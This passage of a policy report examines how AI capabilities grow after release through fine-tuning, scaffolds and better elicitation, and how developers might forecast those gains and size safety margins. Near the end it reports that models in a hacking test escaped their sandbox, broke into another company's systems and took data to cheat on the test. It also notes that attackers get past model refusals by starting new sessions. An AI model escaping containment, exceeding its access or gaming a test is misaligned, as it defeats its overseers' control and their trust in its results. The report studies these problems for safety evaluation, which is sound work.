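where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A sets how fast the score rises. E is the loss at which the ability appears. While L is above E the score stays at B, and once L falls below E the score climbs. Fine-tuning raises E, so a model with a higher loss can succeed. The researchers fitted a curve to E for different amounts of fine-tuning data, then extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gave the loss at which a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

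They tested the method on copies of OpenLLaMA, a series of open-weight models, that the developers had saved at various points in training. They fitted the curve only to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, then checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was close to the true loss on all four tests. Using only earlier and weaker copies, they could predict an ability's appearance at about four times the training compute on MMLU and GSM8K, but only about twice the compute on the other two tests, which cover everyday knowledge and grammar. Van Adrichem and colleagues later used hints to extrapolate much further, by a factor of a thousand.

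The researchers also tried a harder task, a programming test called APPS. The three open LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of its problems. The researchers fine-tuned these models and used the results to predict that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size, so nobody can check the prediction.

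These results mean that an outsider with suitable data can fine-tune a released model to gain an ability that prompting alone would bring out only in a larger model. Testers can also use fine-tuning to forecast such gains. A model just short of the threshold and one far below it both score at chance when prompted, but fine-tuning them on the same examples will show which is closer to it.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused, but the forecast works either way. They expect fine-tuning to be less informative for agents, which have to combine many skills and matter most for tasks such as hacking.

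### Gains that multiply

The effects of scale and later enhancement can multiply. Suppose a developer trains a successor with ten times the compute, and a technique that did nothing for the old model improves the successor as much as a further fivefold increase in training compute would. Someone who uses the technique on both models will see an improvement equivalent to a 50-fold increase in compute, although the developer planned for a tenfold one. Neither a forecast based on plain prompts nor a test of the technique on the old model would have predicted most of that change.

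The same interaction appears with test-time compute, since newer models gain more from a larger token budget. But more capable models don't always gain more. Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting brought little benefit on one-step problems, where PaLM already scored about 90%. They expected it to help most when the task needs several steps, the model is large, and increasing model size has done little to improve results under ordinary prompting. A technique may therefore add nothing to weak models, a great deal to somewhat better ones, and little to models that already do the task well. Testers can reduce the risk of missing such gains with little effort by retrying old techniques on every new model, including those that failed before.

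### Forecasting a technique that already exists

Despite the threshold, researchers later predicted how much step-by-step prompting would help large models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected standard test scores for 77 models from 21 families, all already trained by other people. They found that three underlying measures explained about 97% of the variation in these scores. The most important was a kind of general ability, and the other two corresponded roughly to reasoning and programming.

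To forecast the effect of a technique, they fitted one S-shaped curve relating these measures to GSM8K scores without the technique, and another for scores with it. The distance between the curves is the technique's predicted gain at each level of ability. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest LLaMA 2 model, and tested them on 30 trained with more. The curves accurately predicted the stronger models' scores with step-by-step prompting, both alone and combined with a vote among five answers. The gain from step-by-step prompting grew much faster with ability than the gain from voting.

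This is evidence against the earlier conclusion that gains in larger models can't be predicted from small ones. Wei and colleagues had only three to five model sizes in each family, whereas Ruan and colleagues compared dozens of models with different training data. General knowledge and programming skill predicted well how much a model would gain from reasoning in steps, so forecasts need not rely on size alone. However, small models had improved by 2024, and some of those used to fit the curves had probably already begun to benefit from reasoning in steps.

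The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. Their predictions for several supposedly emergent tasks held up. In a separate test, they predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent from weaker models' results.

This method can only forecast what a known technique will add to a future model. A developer worried about a model it has already released needs to predict the effect of techniques that are not yet known. The developer of GPT-3's successor could use the method to estimate the gain from step-by-step prompting, but nobody could have used it in 2020, before the technique was known, to estimate the gain for GPT-3.

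Eli and Joel tackled this harder problem in 2024 for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management. SaferAI wanted to know how dangerous a model might become after its developer published the weights or someone stole them. Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast enhancements improve over time, measured in compute-equivalent gains. They called their estimates "very rough", said much of the work was guesswork, and concluded that the available data were insufficient. They recommended experiments on how well techniques combine, and testing dangerous skills directly instead of averaging over many tasks.

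### Forecasts for January 2026

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made separate forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation. They ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they added the best scores on public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold.

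To forecast test scores, they first extended the trend in the best models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the expected rating into a test score. When they tried the method on past results from six ordinary tests, its typical error was about 10 percentage points.

| Test | Forecast for January 2026, simple scaffold | Forecast for January 2026, best public scaffold | Forecast date for 90%, simple scaffold | Forecast date for 90%, best public scaffold |
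|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 23 points too low. Claude Opus 4.5, which was already in use by January 2026, solved 76.8% of the problems with only a command line. The high forecast of 87% was only about 10 points above this result. Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold had more tools than the one used with Opus 4.5, so its tools cannot explain why the low forecast fell short. A larger budget may explain some of the difference.

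The size of the elicitation gap is more informative than either score. The forecasts implied that the gap would grow from 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 33 points for the models of early 2026, but it shrank. A fuller set-up added only 7 points to Claude Opus 4's score in 2025, and once a model scored 76.8% with only a bare command line, the gap could be no more than 23.2 points. Developers had trained their models to do much of what elaborate scaffolds used to make them do.

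Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because almost all their data came from models that had improved mainly through pretraining, and reasoning models had only just appeared. As the mistake shows, extending past trends is difficult because a new training method can change both the trend and the value of existing techniques.

On Cybench, the forecasts differed by only 11 points. The researchers thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into raising Cybench scores. Their "high elicitation" forecast is therefore based on how hard people have tried so far, and is a poor guide to what they could achieve by trying harder. A small gap between forecasts on a dangerous task is weak reassurance if few people have published attempts to raise scores on it.

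For RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, they made no high forecast because METR had put little effort into elicitation when producing the scores. Their low forecast was 0.73 for January 2026, where 1 is the level of human experts. They expected models to reach 1 around December 2026, but their 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033. A range that wide, even for a test that already existed, would hardly help a developer decide what to do about a particular model.

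### Whether a scaffolded model previews the next one

A developer might get a more direct forecast by giving a current model the best available scaffold and using the result to predict what the next model will do without one. AISI thinks such experiments show promise as an inexpensive way to forecast capabilities.

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check using simulated computer networks. It describes a scaffold for testing a network's defences, in which the model chooses broad steps and specialised programs carry them out and track progress. Using the same model, the researchers reached an important target in 37 of 40 test networks with the scaffold, but in only 3 with the best earlier system. They found that this division of labour mattered more than the model's size, and even small models succeeded in most networks. The threshold for step-by-step prompting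 is therefore not a general rule, because a scaffold that supplies the missing skills can help weak models too.

Anthropic reported that, in the project's first results, models with the scaffold fully or partly succeeded on nine of ten networks. Without it, they failed almost completely. Anthropic then tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, without the scaffold. It succeeded in two of five attempts on one network where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had needed the scaffold, but it still could not make meaningful progress on five of nine networks.

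The older model's results with the scaffold therefore predicted the direction of change well but its timing poorly. The next generation matched those results without the scaffold on a minority of the networks. Even so, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that models were improving at this "faster than I expected".

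The comparison has other weaknesses. The researchers had built some of the scaffold's tools with these networks in mind, and the networks had no active defences. Anthropic had also deliberately worked to strengthen the newer model's cybersecurity skills for defenders. When the next model will have a skill depends partly on how much its developer chooses to train that skill, which outsiders cannot infer from an older model's scores.

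The preview can also work between models of the same generation. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models on a simulated attack, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, the same model rivalled the top one, Claude Mythos, once the firm gave it a specialised scaffold. This suggests, as a rough rule, that a developer should assume a good scaffold may bring its model up to the level of the best plain model. The rule doesn't cover the best model, which may also improve with a scaffold, because there is no stronger model to indicate by how much.

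### Fixed and changing conditions

Redwood Research's essay on elicitation opens with the strongest reason to doubt any forecast of later gains. It sets a demanding standard by requiring a capability test to produce a number that the model will not exceed in a particular setting. To get this number, the developer has a group of testers, called a red team, play the attackers it is worried about. If the red team is at least as capable as the real attackers, its best result is an upper limit on theirs.

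This can work well while conditions stay fixed. In Redwood's example, the developer hires 100 full-time contractors to stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled. A larger and more varied group helps because elicitation can depend on a single person's idea. In early experiments for the chain-of-thought study, two of the researchers failed to write a prompt that made a model reverse a list of five items, and a colleague then wrote one that worked perfectly.

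The comparison no longer holds once conditions change, because no red team can substitute for the whole research community. Redwood proposes treating a long deployment as a series of short ones, with a new test whenever scaffolds and training methods have improved. The red team can read published research as easily as a lone terrorist can, so it only needs to make better use of that research than the terrorist does, without having to outdo all the world's researchers. This reasoning is weaker for attackers such as government hacking groups, who may have good unpublished techniques of their own.

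Researchers at Rand tested whether AI tools helped people with hacking exercises and found no statistically significant benefit. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rand then gave the same exercises to newer Claude models in Claude Code, which solved every one in under an hour. This shows that a finding about what AI adds can become outdated within about a year. It does not show how much an old model can gain, because both the models and the scaffold had changed.

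Retesting a model protects people only while the developer controls the weights. Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can still find a danger through testing, but it can't change the copies that other people hold.

Hosted and open-weight models therefore need different forecasts. The developer of a hosted model has to forecast gains only until the next test, perhaps three months away. Before publishing the weights, the developer of an open-weight model has to forecast gains for as long as anyone might use the model. Forecasting a few months of progress in known techniques is realistic, but no study has yet shown that anyone can forecast several years of progress in techniques that are not yet known.

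### Sizing a safety margin

A developer that cannot measure a later gain can allow for it with a safety margin. If a score of 50% on a hacking test would be dangerous and the margin is 20 points, the developer acts when its model reaches 30%.

The same improvement is worth different numbers of points at different scores, so the simplest way to size the margin, leaving as many points as enhancements added to earlier models, can be badly wrong. Both Ruan et al. and Pimpale et al. use S-shaped curves, which are flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. With such a curve, it makes more sense to measure a gain by its effect on the odds, the ratio of successes to failures.

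For example, a better scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62.2%. Its odds of solving a task rose from 0.49 (33 to 67) to 1.65 (62.2 to 37.8), a factor of about 3.3. The table shows how the same factor would change other models' starting scores.

| Score at release | Score after the enhancement | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 |
| 5% | 15% | 10 |
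| 20% | 46% | 26 |
| 50% | 77% | 27 |
| 90% | 97% | 7 |

A developer that measured the gain from scaffolds on a model scoring 1% would find a gain of 2 points. If it assumed the same gain for a successor scoring 20%, its estimate would be 24 points too low.

To find the score at which to take precautions, the developer works backwards from the dangerous score. If 50% is dangerous, it divides the corresponding odds of 1 by 3.3 and gets 0.3, which is a score of 23%, leaving a margin of 27 points. If the developer also expects a larger token budget to multiply the odds by 3.3, it divides by 3.3 again and should act at 8%. That is probably too cautious, since the gains from several techniques usually overlap, but the developer can measure the overlap by trying the techniques together.

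The calculation assumes that an enhancement multiplies the odds by the same factor for every model. That assumption fails for step-by-step prompting, where the factor was below 1 for small models and about 6 for the largest PaLM. Developers should therefore measure gains on their newest model, and on tasks as close as possible to the dangerous one. The factor also varies between techniques. METR found no significant gain from replacing its own scaffolds with Claude Code or Codex, while better memory handling roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. To be wrong only rarely, a developer has to plan for the upper end of the range.

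A margin can also be a length of time. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents with the best public scaffolds would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified 22 months before agents with a simple scaffold. A developer that accepted this forecast would treat its model as equivalent to a model from almost two years later with a simple scaffold. The gap turned out to be smaller than forecast, at least on this test. But the calculation based on AISI's token budgets gave about 13 months, which suggests that a margin of a few months would often be too small for a tester who uses a small token budget.

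Better elicitation before release reduces the safety margin a developer needs, because the developer has already measured part of the later gain. Frequent testing also reduces it, but only for a hosted model. A very large margin can class most useful models as dangerous, and the developer then can't tell which of them need the strictest precautions.

### What developers' frameworks say

Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve of these against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI's researchers argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. The table gives the overall scores and those for risk analysis and evaluation,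 the part that covers thresholds.

| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median score for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion in this part would score only 39%, the lowest such figure for any part of the review. The reviewers suggest that the necessary methods may still be under development. The forecasting research supports this explanation, because nobody has reliable estimates of later gains, and a company cannot justify a particular margin without them.

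But developers could do some of the missing work without better forecasts. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. A developer can't set a margin below a danger level it hasn't defined. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then, its Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

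These scores measure written commitments against a standard that the reviewers call aspirational. A company may test more or less carefully than it promises in its framework. The review also predates the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

The reviewers expect developers to keep checking their safeguards after release, since better scaffolds can help attackers even if the model stays the same. For an open-weight model, the framework has to account for such improvements before release.

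## Dangerous capabilities that testing at release missed

People may find a dangerous ability after a model's release because the technique, the computing budget, the tester's skill or the number of users has changed. Whether a competent tester could have found it before release depends on which of these changed.

### Meta's hacking tests

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included exploiting memory errors in small programs. No model did well, and Meta concluded that models were not yet likely to substantially change cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for unknown software flaws at Google's Project Zero, then raised the best score on one group of tests from 5% to 100%.

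Meta tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, not a model of its own. GPT-4 Turbo was already on sale by then, so OpenAI had not relied on this test when deciding to release it.

The tests in this group involve a buffer overflow, in which an input is too long for the memory a program has set aside and spills into adjacent memory. Meta showed the model the whole program and asked for an input that would exploit the error, in a format that did not allow for reasoning. The model could not run the program. Glazunov and Brand let it reason at length and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger. Their scaffold, Naptime, allowed up to 16 steps per attempt and automatically checked whether the attack had worked.

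| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The tests give partial credit, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 with Meta's prompt without fully solving any of them. Glazunov and Brand expected such scores to level off at around 0.50 no matter how many attempts they made. So repeated sampling, which can reveal rare successes in other tests, would not have revealed this ability.

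Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's mentioned that the program contained a memory error to exploit. When the researchers added one sentence saying so to Naptime's prompt, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of the weaker models, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

On a second group of tests, the researchers reported that the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but part of this rise came from changes to the tests. They had added a tool that detects memory errors more reliably, which alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a single attempt from 0.16 to 0.32. Many of the programs also had an unintended weakness that made them easy to crash. After the researchers removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime in 20 attempts, compared with 0.32 for Meta's prompt with the same detection tool.

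Meta could have found most of the improvement itself. Researchers had known about step-by-step prompting since 2022, and Project Zero had been working on its scaffold since mid-2023. Project Zero's team also knew from experience how people find such flaws, but Meta could have hired specialists with similar knowledge.

The higher scores did not mean that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous, because every test program contained an error, whereas much of a security researcher's work is deciding where to look in a large system. Glazunov and Brand thought models needed to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to that work. Meta's conclusion about the practical danger was therefore reasonable, even though its scores were poor evidence for it.

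Willison (2024) reports that by November 2024 Project Zero had used Big Sleep, Naptime's successor, to find an unreported flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, in time for its developers to fix it before a release. Big Sleep was built around Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 with Meta's prompt. It was looking for variants of previously reported flaws, which is easier than searching without a lead. One discovery does not show how often the system succeeds, but anyone relying on Meta's test would have concluded that it never could.

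### Two tests of AI research

Anthropic's release tests for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 included part of RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering on which human experts score about 1. Anthropic measured a score of 0.24 for the new model and 0.21 for its predecessor, known as Sonnet 3.6. METR had already achieved a score of 0.51 with the predecessor on the same tasks.

The new model thus appeared less than half as capable as METR had found the old one to be. The two teams' results for Sonnet 3.6 differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's results for the two models, so the choice of tester affected estimates of how close models were to automating AI research more than the choice of model did.

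METR had found the ability before Anthropic ran its test, so Anthropic could have compared the two results and investigated the discrepancy. Some of the difference may come from the time or number of attempts allowed, which affect RE-Bench scores. A score of 0.51 also doesn't prove that the model was dangerous, since it is only about half the experts' level.

The number of attempts a model gets can by itself make a large difference to its score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic still gave their models only one attempt on such tasks.

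### GPT-5 in a hacking company's software

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it also published a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. OpenAI found that the main reasoning version was about as good at hacking as its older model o3 and below the "High" danger level. The model solved none of five simulated network attacks unaided in 30 attempts at each. OpenAI said the results were probably lower bounds and that better scaffolds could raise them substantially.

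About a week later, XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, reported much better results after putting GPT-5 into its existing agent system (De Moor and Ziegler, 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*). The system's success rate on an internal benchmark was 79% with GPT-5, compared with 55% with its previous combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. In a short test on real targets, the agent broke into nearly twice as many with GPT-5.

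XBOW's system has specialised agents for different kinds of flaw, tools designed for models, and a coordinator that decides which leads to follow. The company built it before GPT-5's release, so OpenAI could have tested the model in a similar system. OpenAI also had a warning in its own results, where a smaller version of GPT-5 did better than the main one on the simulated networks. OpenAI thought this was probably because the main version usually worked at shorter length. A larger model that loses to a smaller one for this reason may well have untapped ability.

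XBOW's figures compare GPT-5 with other models in the same system. They do not measure how much the system added to GPT-5, because the company published no score for GPT-5 without it on the same benchmark. XBOW also had a commercial interest in the result. Its evidence mainly suggests that a model can look no better than its predecessor in one scaffold but much better than other models in another.

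OpenAI also commissioned Irregular to test GPT-5 before release. Irregular gave the model 50 turns per challenge and tried to bring out its best performance. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, including several that o3 had failed. Irregular found it smarter than earlier models but too unreliable to be a useful hacking tool. Irregular had therefore noticed the improvement before release, although it disagreed with XBOW about how much it mattered. XBOW did not dispute OpenAI's rating, so the case is weak evidence that testing missed a dangerous model.

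OpenAI first applied its safeguards for "High" hacking ability to a general-purpose model seven months after releasing GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). That was a newer model, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI had rated GPT-5 wrongly.

### Attacks with cheap open models

Real attacks can reveal dangers that tests do not cover. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining automated hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The frameworks are scaffolds that security testers use to look for weaknesses in their clients' systems. The most prominent was Artex, which attackers had reportedly used against the European Commission.

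The NCSC did not consider the attacks novel. Attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, and the agents' tools offered "no new capability". The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But it also thought the frameworks made attackers more capable, because the software works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, learns from each failure immediately and costs little to run. The software is also noisy on a network, which helps defenders spot it, although later frameworks may be stealthier.

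An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little skill an attacker may need. In Johnson (2026), *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says the attacker picked the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the agent found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a common weakness that lets an outsider send commands to a website's database. Loui said that good scaffolds can turn even older open models such as DeepSeek's into powerful hacking tools. The models' safeguards are easy to bypass, and if a model refuses, the attacker can start a new session.

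A competent tester could have found this ability by running the models in such a framework. OpenAI's simulated networks in 2025 already included an SQL injection attack on an online shop. But neither Martin nor Johnson matches an attack to a model's score at release, so the reports do not prove that a developer's test missed anything. The change was mainly in the number, speed and cost of attacks. A test of whether a model can break into one server would not predict how many people will use it to attack thousands of servers.

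The NCSC had foreseen this kind of attack. In an assessment of the period to 2027, it expected AI to improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones, and was almost certain that most groups would use or adapt commercial and open models. It was harder to tell when such attacks had begun. Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, published on 3 November, reported that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly found software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September.

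On 1 December the NCSC published a blog post with a more alarming title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the warning came after two AI models succeeded on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, in which the testers had not planted a flaw. The warning is consistent with the November report, because that report was about attacks already happening and the warning was about what the best models could do in a test.

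Some serious incidents happened during testing itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recounts that they used a previously unknown flaw and took information that helped them cheat on the test. The test revealed this dangerous ability only after the isolation had failed. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) notes that most of these cases involved basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

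### Biology

Biology has no equally clear public example of a model that proved more dangerous than its release tests suggested. When GPT-5 was tested for release, SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI models, found that it answered 41% of questions correctly on a virology test on which human experts averaged 23%. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and added safeguards, so a later discovery of dangerous knowledge would not contradict that assessment.

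Written tests can also make a model look more useful to an attacker than it is. CSIS describes a study in which people without expertise tried to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for people with a leading model as for those with only the internet. If 10% succeeded with the internet alone, about 34% would succeed with the model. But when 153 people attempted the laboratory work, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on how many completed several stages. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, and later models may help more. Still, a model that scores higher on written tests after release may not make someone more able to produce a virus.

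In August 2026, researchers reported a more concrete biological result from fine-tuning. They had used fine-tuned genomic models, which generate DNA sequences instead of text, to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 were viable. This took expert researchers, DNA synthesis and a laboratory, so prompting the original models in a release test could not have shown whether they could help design a working virus. A developer could have run a similar experiment, but it would have cost much more than a set of exam questions, and working with viruses that infect people would have carried its own risks.

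### A mathematical discovery

A harmless example from mathematics shows how much can depend on someone asking the right question. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns functions built from polynomials that take a list of numbers and return another of the same length. The conjecture was that if nearby inputs always give different outputs, then any two inputs must do so, however far apart they are.

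On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a function that breaks this rule, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The function takes three numbers and returns three, and it gives (−1/4, 0, 0) for each of the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) explains that anyone can check the example quickly but that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it. The function's coefficients have to satisfy more than a thousand equations at once. The conjecture is still open for functions of two numbers.

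Anthropic had released Fable 5 by June, when nobody yet knew that the conjecture was false, so nobody could have listed refuting it among the model's abilities. Tests made of solved problems could have shown that the model was good at mathematics, but not which open problems it could settle. Unless Anthropic changed the weights before 19 July, the released model already had the ability needed for this result.

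The change after release was that a mathematician with the right knowledge gave the model the problem. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Alpöge, in announcing the counterexample, credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Computer checks of the counterexample appeared the same day. A tester could have tried the same problem before release, but would have had to choose it from thousands of others without knowing which ones the model could solve.

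Asking a model directly is a poor way to learn about such an ability. A couple of days after the discovery, John D. Cook asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem remained open (Cook, 2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*). The reply reflected what Claude had learned in training and didn't show what a model could find if asked to look for a counterexample.

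The same could happen with a dangerous ability. Finding an unknown software flaw is like finding a mathematical counterexample, because an attacker can check a candidate quickly and testers do not know the answers in advance. Testers can give a model real software to examine, but they cannot cover every program its users will later try.

### How common the gaps are

Reports like these can show that a particular test understated what a model could do, but not how often this happens. Suppose 100 teams try to improve on release scores, five succeed, and only those five publish. The published record would look the same if only ten teams had tried and the five that succeeded had published, even though the success rate would be ten times as high.

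Teams also tend to retry tests they suspect are weak. Glazunov and Brand retried Meta's test because its approach conflicted with their experience of finding flaws. Their result is good evidence about that test but a poor basis for estimating the average error in developers' tests. METR's comparison of its scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex is a useful exception, because METR published it even though the commercial products brought no significant improvement.

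Successes can also go unreported, because an attacker who finds a better method has good reason to hide it and a developer may keep a dangerous result private. Nobody knows whether these hidden successes outnumber the unreported failures, so the published cases could make gaps look either more common or rarer than they are.

Large collections of cases can have the same problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose accounts with enough detail to classify the techniques used, so they are not a random sample even of the accounts it banned. The collection shows which techniques people used, but not what share of users are malicious or how often a model's release tests had missed the ability involved.

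Many developers haven't defined a danger level, so it is often unclear whether a release test reached the wrong conclusion. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI judged that the model was not dangerous but did not say what score would have changed its mind. If someone later raised the score to 90%, we would know that the release test had underestimated the model's ability, but not whether the model had crossed a danger level.

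To estimate how common large gaps are, researchers would have to choose models and tests at random, decide in advance what counts as a large gap, and publish every result. If 20 such retests found no large gap, they could be 95% confident that a similar team could find one in fewer than about 14% of the tests they were sampling from. The estimate would cover only the techniques and budgets those teams had.
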